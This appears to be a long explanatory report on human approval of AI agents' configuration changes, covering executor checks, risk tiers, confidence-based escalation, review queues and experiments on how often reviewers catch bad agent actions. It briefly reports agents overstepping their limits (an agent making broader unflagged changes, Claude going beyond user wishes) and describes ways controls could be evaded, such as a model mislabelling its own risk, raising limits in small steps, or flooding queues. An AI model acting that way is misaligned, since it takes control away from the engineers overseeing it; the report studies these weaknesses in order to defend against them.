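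To block a change that doesn't match what the reviewer approved, EffectMatch needs a complete description of the approved result, written in advance by someone other than the agent, and a system that can hold the change back for inspection. Many remote services can't hold changes back, so with them EffectMatch can only detect the mismatch afterwards and stop the steps that follow.

### The four conditions in Guarded Commits

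*Guarded Commits* combines several of these checks into a rule for the executor. The executor alone holds the credential, and it may act only if four conditions hold:

1. The workflow went through the kind of approval step that this action requires. An approval on one branch of the workflow does not cover a different branch that skips the step.
2. The decision rests on the same version of the rules, and the same earlier records, that the software fixed when the transaction began.
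3. The change about to run is identical to the approved one, including any edits the reviewer made.
4. If the software reuses an earlier decision or applies an automation rule, that shortcut passes its own tests. Reuse also requires a new record.

None of the four conditions compares the live value with the one the reviewer saw. At 10:55 in the example, the change to 1,000 would still match its approval, so the executor could overwrite the engineer's 200. A company using the design would need to include the old value in the approved change and have the executor check that the live value still matches it.

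Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the first condition on 999 synthetic workflow plans, some intact and others with a missing approval step, the wrong kind of step or a step that covered only some branches. The checker classified all 999 correctly. They call this a unit test of the algorithm, and it doesn't show how well the design would withstand a real attempt to bypass it.

They also replayed 271,035 recorded cases from three public datasets. The replay reproduced the recorded hash for all 252,386 cases that included the reviewed text. That result is useful for auditors but provides little evidence about whether the gate would stop a bad change, because the replay involved no live system.

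### Reusing an earlier decision

The replay also tested how many reviews the software could skip by reusing past decisions. Reuse requires the same policy version, an equivalent context, and evidence that the earlier reviewer is still qualified to approve. When the software reuses a decision, it writes a new record that points to the original. The team also tried adding automation rules, such as letting through pull requests that change only documentation. Disagreement in the table is the share of all cases in which the result differed from the recorded human decision.

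| Workload | Cases | Avoided by reuse | Disagreement | Avoided by reuse and rules | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests written by AI agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Machine translations for Wikipedia | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Suggestions to writers | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

The disagreement rates are higher when calculated only over the reviews that the software skipped, at about 1% for pull requests, 42% for translations and 38% for writing suggestions. Much of the disagreement came from one translation rule, which skipped human review for short passages that passed some automatic checks. People had changed roughly 63% of the passages it let through. The records show which rule was responsible, but a keyword search found explanations for only 13.8% of the disagreements among all the skipped translations.

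A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, because an editor may polish a translation that was already acceptable. The figures show how often a context recurred, but they leave out one of the tests for reuse because the public datasets contain no evidence of the reviewers' qualifications. The design covers only one approver per gate, and the team did not compare it with an approval system in use.

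Configuration changes most resemble the pull requests, where exact repeats were rare and reusing approvals saved almost no work. Reuse could also be risky. Suppose a reviewer approved raising tenant 212's limit from 500 to 1,000 last month, when the servers had room for 4,000 more requests a second. The company later lowered the limit again, and the model now proposes the same change when the servers have room for only 200 more. For pull requests, the software compares the repository, the policy version, the diff and the results of automatic checks. Unless one of those checks reports spare capacity, the two proposals look the same, and the old approval would authorise a change that could overload the servers.

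Even a fresh approval that passes every check may be a mistake. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their conditions don't establish that the reviewer decided correctly, and Davineni leaves the choice of change to human review. If the reviewer had approved a limit of 5,000 for tenant 212 with both designs in place, the executor would have found the approval valid and set that limit.

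## Which changes go to a reviewer, and how many a queue can carry

A reviewer who spends four minutes on each proposal can review 15 an hour, and an AI system can draft far more than that. A company therefore has to decide which changes need human review. It could require review for every change, for changes above a set level of risk, or only for changes where the model's confidence is low.

### Reviewing every change

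Under full review, nobody has to predict which changes are dangerous, and every change has a named approver. But it takes reviewers' time, which software teams are already short of. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 42% of developers felt more pressure to review quickly than before, and 13% felt less.

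*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that aimed to double its merged pull requests per engineer. The load on each reviewer doubled too, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Engineers reverted changes at about the same rate as before, so the study doesn't show that lighter review let more serious faults through.

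More review can make a system less safe, at least in theory. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a fixed number of requests and then gets steadily worse. The test used 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent only the 64% of actions that software scored as riskiest. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one bad action among many harmless ones. But the result follows from the assumed fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people.

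### Sorting changes by risk

A risk tier is a class of changes that go through the same checks. AWS's *Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, a page of advice on running AI agents, sorts changes to the agents themselves into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Required before release |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor rewording of a prompt, logging settings | Automated checks |
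| Medium | A new tool integration, different model parameters | Automated checks and peer review |
| High | More autonomy, a different model, modified guardrails | Automated checks and approval by several people, including a technical lead and a business owner |

The automated checks run first in every tier, so nobody spends time reviewing a change that fails them. AWS advises against requiring human sign-off for every change because the delays tempt people to bypass the process.

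When an agent proposes a change to a running system, the worst of three factors should decide the tier: reversibility, blast radius, and privilege, meaning the power the change gives to a person or program. Deleting one tenant's database affects only that tenant, but it may be permanent. Adding an account to the list of reviewers is easy to undo and breaks nothing at first, but the new account could approve any change.

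Ao and colleagues describe NOVA, another Tencent system, which handles tasks at four levels of complexity. It works alone on the two simplest levels and with a person on the other two. Complexity would be a poor guide to risk for changes to live settings, because a single short command can delete a database.

Ordinary software should assign each change a tier based on its content, because a model that labelled its own proposals could put a dangerous one in the lowest tier. Labels also vary with the reviewer. When Turan had a language model judge the 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers, the pragmatic one called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. A written limit such as "no more than 1,000 requests a second" leaves less room for disagreement.

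A model can also get around a tier's limit in small steps. If the lowest tier allows any change that at most doubles a rate limit, four proposals in a row could raise tenant 212's limit from 500 to 8,000. The software should therefore compare each new value with the last one that a person approved.

Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built a prototype that used a small AI model to sort a coding agent's actions. The prototype automatically approved routine actions 90% of the time and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on the website for Anthropic's Claude. Zhou shelved the prototype when Claude Code gained its own classifier. The post doesn't report how many sensitive actions the small model misclassified as routine, so readers can't tell whether the sorting was safe.

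### Asking a person only when the model is unsure

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) work out that a model should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − c_r/c_w, where c_r is the cost of a review and c_w is the cost of a wrong change. The threshold is 90% when a mistake costs ten times as much as a review, and 99.9% when it causes an outage that costs a thousand times as much.

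The rule relies on the model accurately estimating its own chance of being right. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict whether solutions to 100 coding tasks would work. After seeing the finished solutions, Gemini 3 Pro predicted an average success rate of 77%, but the true rate was 22%. Across all models and methods, 62% of predictions on failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher.

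Rescaling can correct the average without making the predictions much more useful. After rescaling, GPT-5.2 Codex's stated confidence closely matched its success rate. But its score for a success was higher than its score for a failure only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A company could not use such scores to pick out the bad proposals.

These models date from around the end of 2025, and training can improve on their results. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model on simulated household, text-game and shopping tasks. The figure equivalent to that 58% rose from near chance to between 68% and 85%, depending on the task. In a separate experiment on the household tasks, the average gap between confidence and actual success fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12. That is a big improvement, but the confidence estimates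 are still far too imprecise for a threshold of 99.9%.

Models also differ in how readily they hand decisions to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models the likely accuracy of their predictions and let them act or hand over to a person. GPT-5-mini tended to act once the accuracy passed 53%, while GPT-5-nano tended to act only above 91%. If a company lets the model determine when to hand over, switching models could therefore change which proposals reach a reviewer.

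Ao and colleagues reject confidence-based review for the Tencent platform because every fix there alters shared infrastructure and the company needs a record of who approved which override and when. They argue that without the approval step, nobody could trace an incident to a particular approval.

Their argument about records is not decisive, because a log can show that software applied a change automatically and which engineer wrote the rule allowing it. Their point about shared infrastructure is a good reason to review changes with a large blast radius, which risk tiers already require.

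The diagnoses that broke business rules the model had no access to are a stronger argument, because a model's confidence can't reflect information it doesn't have. A model could be highly confident, and correct, that tenant 212 needs more than 500 requests a second without any information about the servers' spare capacity.

Low confidence therefore justifies more scrutiny, but high confidence is a poor reason to skip review. On the Tencent platform, if the model's reported confidence is below 0.4, the software disables the approve button and the operator has to write the fix by hand. An overconfident model will rarely trigger that rule, though.

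### Approving routine changes in advance

A standing approval is one decision by a person that covers a class of future changes. Software then applies any change in that class without review at the approval gate, although the model still has no authority of its own. A standing approval differs from reusing a past decision because the approver knows when deciding that the approval will cover later cases and can set limits for them.

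At the company with 400 tenants, a standing approval might allow the executor to raise a tenant's limit from 500 to 1,000. The approval should name the engineer responsible and expire after, say, 90 days. It also needs a condition on the combined increase. The servers have room for 4,000 more requests a second at the busiest hour, and each increase could use 500, so eight increases would take all of it, yet a ninth would look as routine as the first. The executor should check the remaining capacity before each increase, and suspend the standing approval if one goes wrong.

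Staged rollout can make more changes suitable for this treatment. Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other companies' websites, had global outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025. It then built Snapstone, which bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it gradually, monitors network health and rolls the change back automatically if something breaks. Cloudflare says most of its internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network at once.

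The company also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Changes to Workers, its service for running customers' programs, go to free customers first. Cloudflare predicts that if a change broke traffic there, the system would now reverse it after it had affected only a small percentage of free customers, far fewer than in the past.

A smaller blast radius and a fast rollback can justify moving a change to a lower tier, but only if monitoring shows the harm quickly and rollback can undo it. A limit of 5,000 for tenant 212 would pass every rollout stage because the tenant sends only 700 requests a second. A firewall rule that lets attackers in may cause no errors, and no rollback can recover stolen data. Such changes should stay in the tier they would have without staged rollout.

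### Letting the agent act within limits

Some engineers would go further and replace approval with bounded autonomy, in which an agent acts within fixed limits and people review the results later. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an executive at Extreme Networks describes an agent that finds a misconfigured network policy at 2 a.m. The agent checks that its fix falls within its limits, applies it and restores the network. In the morning, a person reads the summary and logs. If nobody was awake to approve the fix until eight, waiting for approval would have prolonged the fault by six hours.

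Vorwerck adds that in Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Code's classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers did when clicking through prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the post doesn't give the numbers.

The TechRadar article also describes a counterexample. At 4 a.m., a second agent at another company fixes a similar fault but makes three other changes, all broader than intended. Nothing in its limits required it to flag them, so the person who reads the logs in the morning assumes that all is well. The article attributes this to poor controls. But in both stories the person looked at the logs and moved on, so the later review protected nobody and only the limits on the agents made a difference.

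Bounded autonomy makes sense for changes that would qualify for a standing approval, so the disagreement is about how wide the limits should be. The TechRadar author recommends that agents start by making suggestions and earn more freedom over time. A company should decide how much freedom an agent has earned separately for each kind of change, because 200 good rate-limit proposals are little evidence that it will propose good firewall rules. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the business software company Gusto, relies on the classifier for most of his work but checks every action by hand when Claude Code is working on production infrastructure.

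### What one reviewer can handle

Whatever rule a company chooses, reviewers need enough time to handle the proposals it sends them. Suppose one reviewer handles an average of 15 proposals an hour and λ arrive each hour. In the simplest queueing model, the mean time from arrival to decision is 1/(15 − λ) hours, and the share of proposals that take longer than t hours is e^(−(15 − λ)t).

| Arrivals an hour | Mean time to decision | Over 30 minutes if none leave the queue | Unopened after 30 minutes if these leave the queue |
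|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.5 minutes | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 | 20 minutes | 22% | 4% |
| 14 | 1 hour | 61% | 8% |
| 18 | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually | 20% |

Increasing arrivals from 12 to 14 triples the mean time, even though the reviewer has the capacity to read them all. A reviewer who is busy 93% of the time has little spare time to catch up after several proposals arrive together.

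The third column ignores the effect of expiry on the queue. If the software removes proposals that nobody has opened within 30 minutes, the reviewer has more time for the others, and far fewer expire. The last column allows for this. At 14 arrivals an hour, 61% of proposals run late without expiry, while 8% expire unread with it. The faults that the expired proposals were meant to fix may remain, however, and if the model resubmits those proposals, much of the load comes back.

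The model assumes one reviewer who is always available, does nothing else and takes proposals in order of arrival. It also assumes that proposals arrive randomly and independently at a constant average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, so they vary a lot around the four-minute average. The figures are long-run averages. Real faults often come in bursts, because one broken server can set off dozens of alerts, so delays during an outage would be worse than in the table.

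The effect of uneven review times is easier to see in a more general formula that Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply to human review of AI output. The mean wait before a review starts is

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, m is the mean review time and c² measures how much review times vary. At 14 arrivals an hour, the simplest model has c² = 1 and gives a wait of 56 minutes, plus four for the review. If every review took exactly four minutes, c² would be 0 and the wait would be 28 minutes. If most were quick but a few took very long, c² might be 3 and the wait 112 minutes.

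Bartolucci and Vivo also count the repair work that comes back when a reviewer misses an error. Suppose 5% of reviews lead to a repair that takes the same reviewer 30 minutes. Each proposal then takes 5.5 minutes on average, so 12 proposals an hour create 66 minutes of work. The queue would grow without limit, even though the reviewer appeared to have time to spare under the original figures.

A reviewer with a long queue may read each proposal less carefully. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this is rational, because every minute spent on one proposal delays all the others. The queue may then look healthy on a dashboard because the reviews have become worse.

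A better way to shorten the mean time is a standing approval that covers half of the 14 proposals, which would cut it from an hour to 7.5 minutes. Another is a second reviewer sharing the same queue, which would cut it to about five minutes.

A company can also limit reviewers' workload. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a design for reviewing AI output where mistakes are costly, caps total review time in each period, for example at 100 hours a week. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum load per reviewer for each risk tier. When more work arrives than that limit allows, the system should slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

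### Who reviews, and in what order

The right reviewer is usually the setting's owner, the person or team responsible for it. Tenant 212's limit has two owners. The tenant knows how much traffic its offices need, and the company's platform team knows how much the servers can handle. The proposal should go to the platform team because an overload would affect everyone.

Code ownership is easy to neglect. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 67.5% of AI-assisted pull requests came from contributors who did not own the code. Projects approved AI-assisted requests from contributors with little ownership faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. Without AI, non-owners' requests took longer.

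Under separation of duties, an engineer who prompts a model to draft a change counts as the requester and can't approve it, even though the model wrote the text. A night shift with only one engineer can't meet this rule, so it should have standing approvals for routine repairs and a colleague on call to approve the rest.

Duplicate proposals waste reviewers' time. If one fault triggers five alerts, the model may propose the same change five times. The software can merge proposals that have the same target, old value and new value. Proposals that set the same target to different values should appear side by side, so the reviewer can choose between them.

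A decision can also arrive twice. The Tencent platform described by Ao and colleagues gives each request an identifier computed from its content and ignores a repeat of the same decision. But if one channel sends an approval and another sends a rejection, the platform records both without guaranteeing their order. A safer queue would accept only the first decision and alert both people to the conflict.

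The order of review should depend on how much harm a delay would do. First come, first served is fair but can leave an urgent repair behind a dozen minor ones. If two of the 14 proposals an hour are urgent and go to the front, then in the simplest model they wait about four minutes instead of 56, and the other 12 wait about 65.

The model's confidence could also help determine the order of the queue. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' confidence scores are useful for ranking but not as probabilities. Using the scores to order the queue is less risky than using them to skip review, because a bad score only delays a proposal. Kaddour and colleagues' results suggest the benefit may be small.

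### Emergency changes

During an outage, even a short queue may be too slow, and AWS warns that people bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies. A company should provide an official emergency route, often called "break glass", so that engineers don't invent their own. This route should give a named person temporary access to a few specific actions, alert colleagues immediately and require a review afterwards. The model should not be able to open it, because it could then label any fault an emergency and bypass approval.

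The emergency route also has to work when other systems are down. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so a network-wide outage could lock engineers out of the tools they needed to end the outage. Only a few people could use the old emergency routes, which reached few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup routes for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in a drill on 7 April 2026.

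An emergency route can develop its own queue. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a separate route for submissions that exceed normal capacity, with an identity check at the entrance. Submissions will back up there if they arrive faster than staff can check identities. A company that uses its emergency route every day probably has too few reviewers or too few standing approvals.

### When nobody answers

A proposal that expires without a decision must have no effect, as if a reviewer had rejected it. In the Tencent pilot, a test user left one request unanswered, and the run did not advance.

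For low-risk changes, AWS instead suggests automatic approval if the approver doesn't respond in time. This keeps work moving, but the waiting period achieves little, because 30 minutes without a response doesn't make an unsafe change safer. A change that is safe enough to apply unread could be applied immediately under a standing approval.

The rule is a kind of veto window, so more changes take effect unread on busy days. Under the assumptions in the table, 4% of changes would take effect unread at 12 arrivals an hour and 20% at 18. Anyone who wanted to get a bad change through could flood the queue and wait.

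Rejecting a proposal because nobody answered can also do harm, since tenant 212's customers keep getting errors while the proposal sits unread. For higher-risk changes, AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a backup approver, which avoids treating a missing reply as approval. The software should do this well before the deadline, for example after ten minutes, and alert the on-call engineer if the proposal expires anyway.

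## How often reviewers catch a bad proposal

In four recent experiments, people reviewing the work or actions of AI systems stopped between 14% and 76% of the bad ones. The experiments used shell commands, short programs and simulated everyday tasks, so they didn't measure how often engineers catch bad configuration changes to systems they run. They do show what makes reviewers miss problems and which remedies help.

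### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) distinguishes two errors that result from it. A commission error is following wrong advice despite evidence against it, such as approving a proposed value of 5,000 when the screen shows that the servers lack the capacity for it. An omission error is failing to act because the machine raised no alert. A reviewer who looks for faults only when the model reports low confidence will make omission errors.

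Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as the number of approval requests grows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes it to having to click "approve" constantly when using a coding agent.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust the model too much, can affect a reviewer from the first proposal of the day. Approval fatigue develops over a long run of requests, and it would also affect someone reviewing changes written by colleagues. The two often occur together, but sending a reviewer fewer proposals addresses only the fatigue.

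*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces these problems to Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about the "ironies of automation" in 1983. When a machine takes over routine work, people have to supervise it but lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later studies found that people monitor a machine less closely when it is usually right. Similarly, few people paid attention to the permissions they granted when installing a phone app, and people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked familiar.

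### What people missed in three experiments

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning the code broke a requirement but passed the supplied checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%.

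Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but often the wrong kind. In one task, code meant to add up a member's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Across all 71 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35, and in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

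Participants were also confident when they were wrong. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they failed to fix, so asking them whether they were sure would have caught few of those defects. Skill seemed to help, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although the groups had only six or seven people each. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

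In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed 80 volunteers 12 approval requests each from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. With an ordinary prompt that described only the next action, volunteers stopped 45% of the bad requests.

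Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these actions. Some of their approvals were probably deliberate, since 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested call that did no obvious harm.

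### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic switched new sessions on several plans to "auto mode", in which a second model, called the classifier, checks the riskier actions instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the numbers behind Anthropic's claim that this is safer than having people click through prompts.

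A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

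The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

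If a refusal from either the person or the classifier were enough to stop a command, they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier would have blocked alone.

The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% (six of 116) of those it allowed, where a second check would have been most useful. If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116.

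The total of 943 also depends on treating the classifier's refusal as final. In many gates, a person can approve what the software flags. Yan tested this arrangement with a second group of participants, who saw prompts only for the ten actions a model had escalated. These included all seven actions that went beyond the task, and participants approved those seven 46% of the time. Participants saw a neutral description of each action, with no warning that the model had found a problem. A gate that combines machine and human review should show reviewers the problem the model found, and it should not let a single reviewer approve the most dangerous changes once the model has flagged them.

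Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who click fastest may be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue also can't be the main reason for the low overall block rate, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

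### How far the result applies to configuration changes

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had a commercial reason to show that fewer interruptions are safe. The testers also had nothing to lose, because the systems weren't theirs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that having a stake matters. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. The strongest evidence of bias came mainly from people with no stake in the task or no experience of it, many of them paid online workers. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work. An engineer who is on call for the servers may well catch more than 13.6%.

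A reviewer also learns less from a shell command than from a configuration diff. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format in use, while requests to edit files often include a preview of the diff. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files, gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

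A diff is easier to read, but the mistake in it may be harder to see because a rate limit of 5,000 looks like any other. The commands Anthropic chose were clearly dangerous.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Those who said they inspected diffs were less likely to report approving changes to production configuration without close review. But developers who reviewed code carefully in general were not clearly more careful about approvals. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without reading them more often than those who did not.

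Anthropic's usage figures show a similar contrast between kinds of request. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier article. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts concern harmless commands. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. They may reject a plan only because they want to adjust it, so 39% is not a catch rate for dangerous plans. The figures do show that users push back much more when Claude Code asks about something they can understand and have a view on. A configuration proposal that shows the target, the old and new values and the evidence is more like a plan than a one-line command.

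In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly labelled the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as having the user's consent. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), which does not authorise overwriting the code's shared history.

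The classifier in that article reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the data the agent's tools return. So it would have had no more basis for flagging a limit of 5,000 than the reviewer at 10:31 did.

A machine check can do better when it has the right information. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from and compares every action with the user's instructions. It detected 89% of 120 scripted violations and raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless cases. Without the user's instructions, its detection rate for violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86% to 38%, and false alarms tripled. A company would similarly have to give its checker the capacity figures and the rules for each setting.

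Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that the classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

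Catch rates in the four experiments varied roughly with how common the bad items were.

| Reviewers | What they reviewed | How common bad items were | Bad items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers (Anthropic) | An agent's commands | One in each session | 13.6% |
| 36 programmers (Dissanayake and colleagues) | An agent's code | Silent defects in a third of tasks | 39% |
| 34 people approving every action (Yan) | An assistant's everyday actions | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
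| 80 volunteers (Hossain and colleagues) | An agent's office tasks | Half | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |

The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that reviewers caught fewer bad proposals because those proposals were rare. But Hossain and colleagues also expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, and most proposals at a gate that works well should be sound. The higher figures in the table are therefore probably too optimistic for everyday use.

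### Ben Green's objection to relying on oversight

Green's objection is broader than the claim that reviewers miss things. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of algorithms in government, including the EU AI Act, which was then a proposal. In a typical case, a judge sees a computed risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant awaiting trial.

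"The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" argues that people can't do the oversight that these policies require. When London police tried live facial recognition, officers judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overruled their risk-assessment algorithms, they often did so to detain people whom the algorithm would have released. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

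He concludes from this that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise justify, because a person makes the final decision. When the algorithm causes harm, that person is blamed instead of the agency or the vendor.

A company would repeat this mistake if it let a model of unknown accuracy propose firewall rules on the grounds that an engineer approves every one, then blamed the engineer for the first bad rule that got through.

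The evidence on the first step is less one-sided than Green's conclusion suggests. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The studies of experts doing familiar work also suggest that reviewers can catch errors, and Hossain and colleagues found that people stopped far more bad requests when the screen gave them better information. Configuration changes also have defences that jailing decisions lack, such as staged rollout and rollback.

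His second point holds even if reviewers are fairly good. Having a gate doesn't show that the proposals sent through it are safe enough to make, because a reviewer who catches three out of four bad proposals still approves the fourth. That miss rate may be tolerable for changes to rate limits but unacceptable for deleting databases.

Green wants to keep human oversight, but he wants agencies first to justify in writing why they should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval. Similarly, before a company lets a model propose firewall rules for live systems, it could measure how many bad proposals its reviewers catch.

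### Remedies that researchers have tested

Sending people fewer requests, the most obvious answer to approval fatigue, showed no benefit in Yan's experiment with real people. Participants who received 18 prompts blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, while those who received only the ten escalated prompts blocked 53.9%. Turan had predicted from a simulation that fewer requests would help.

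A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan did not assign everyone in this group at random, so part of the difference may come from who was in it.

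Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Anthropic's lowest figure came after 50 prompts. Fewer requests could still help a reviewer who sees dozens a day, but the evidence for that is indirect.

Better information has stronger support. Hossain and colleagues gave each of their four groups a different screen.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
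|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Stating the combined effect as well may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen, the adjusted difference could be anything from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to four more. Stating the combined effect made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People also found the two screens with the most information more tiring and approved slightly fewer good requests. An extra 17 seconds is a small addition to the review of a configuration change,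 which might take four minutes.

Rejecting a proposal should be easy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort. A gate that requires a written reason for rejections but not approvals gives a busy reviewer the same incentive to let mistakes through.

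Another remedy is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the model's. At the company with 400 tenants, the screen could show only the alert and the traffic figures until the reviewer enters a new limit. A reviewer who had already entered 1,000 would be more likely to question the model's proposal of 5,000.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their minds 67 times about whether the share was above 25%. They corrected a mistake 29 times and abandoned a correct judgement 38 times, or in about 7% of all assessments. Because the 560 include cases where the AI was right, the experts followed wrong advice more than 7% of the time when they received it. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often,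 but when they did, it made their new estimates less accurate.

The 7% figure doesn't measure how much judging first helped, because that would require a comparison with people who saw the advice from the start. Dissanayake and colleagues cite earlier work on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before or while they receive a suggestion and can reduce their reliance on wrong advice. Judging each change twice takes time, so this approach suits the highest risk tier better than routine changes.

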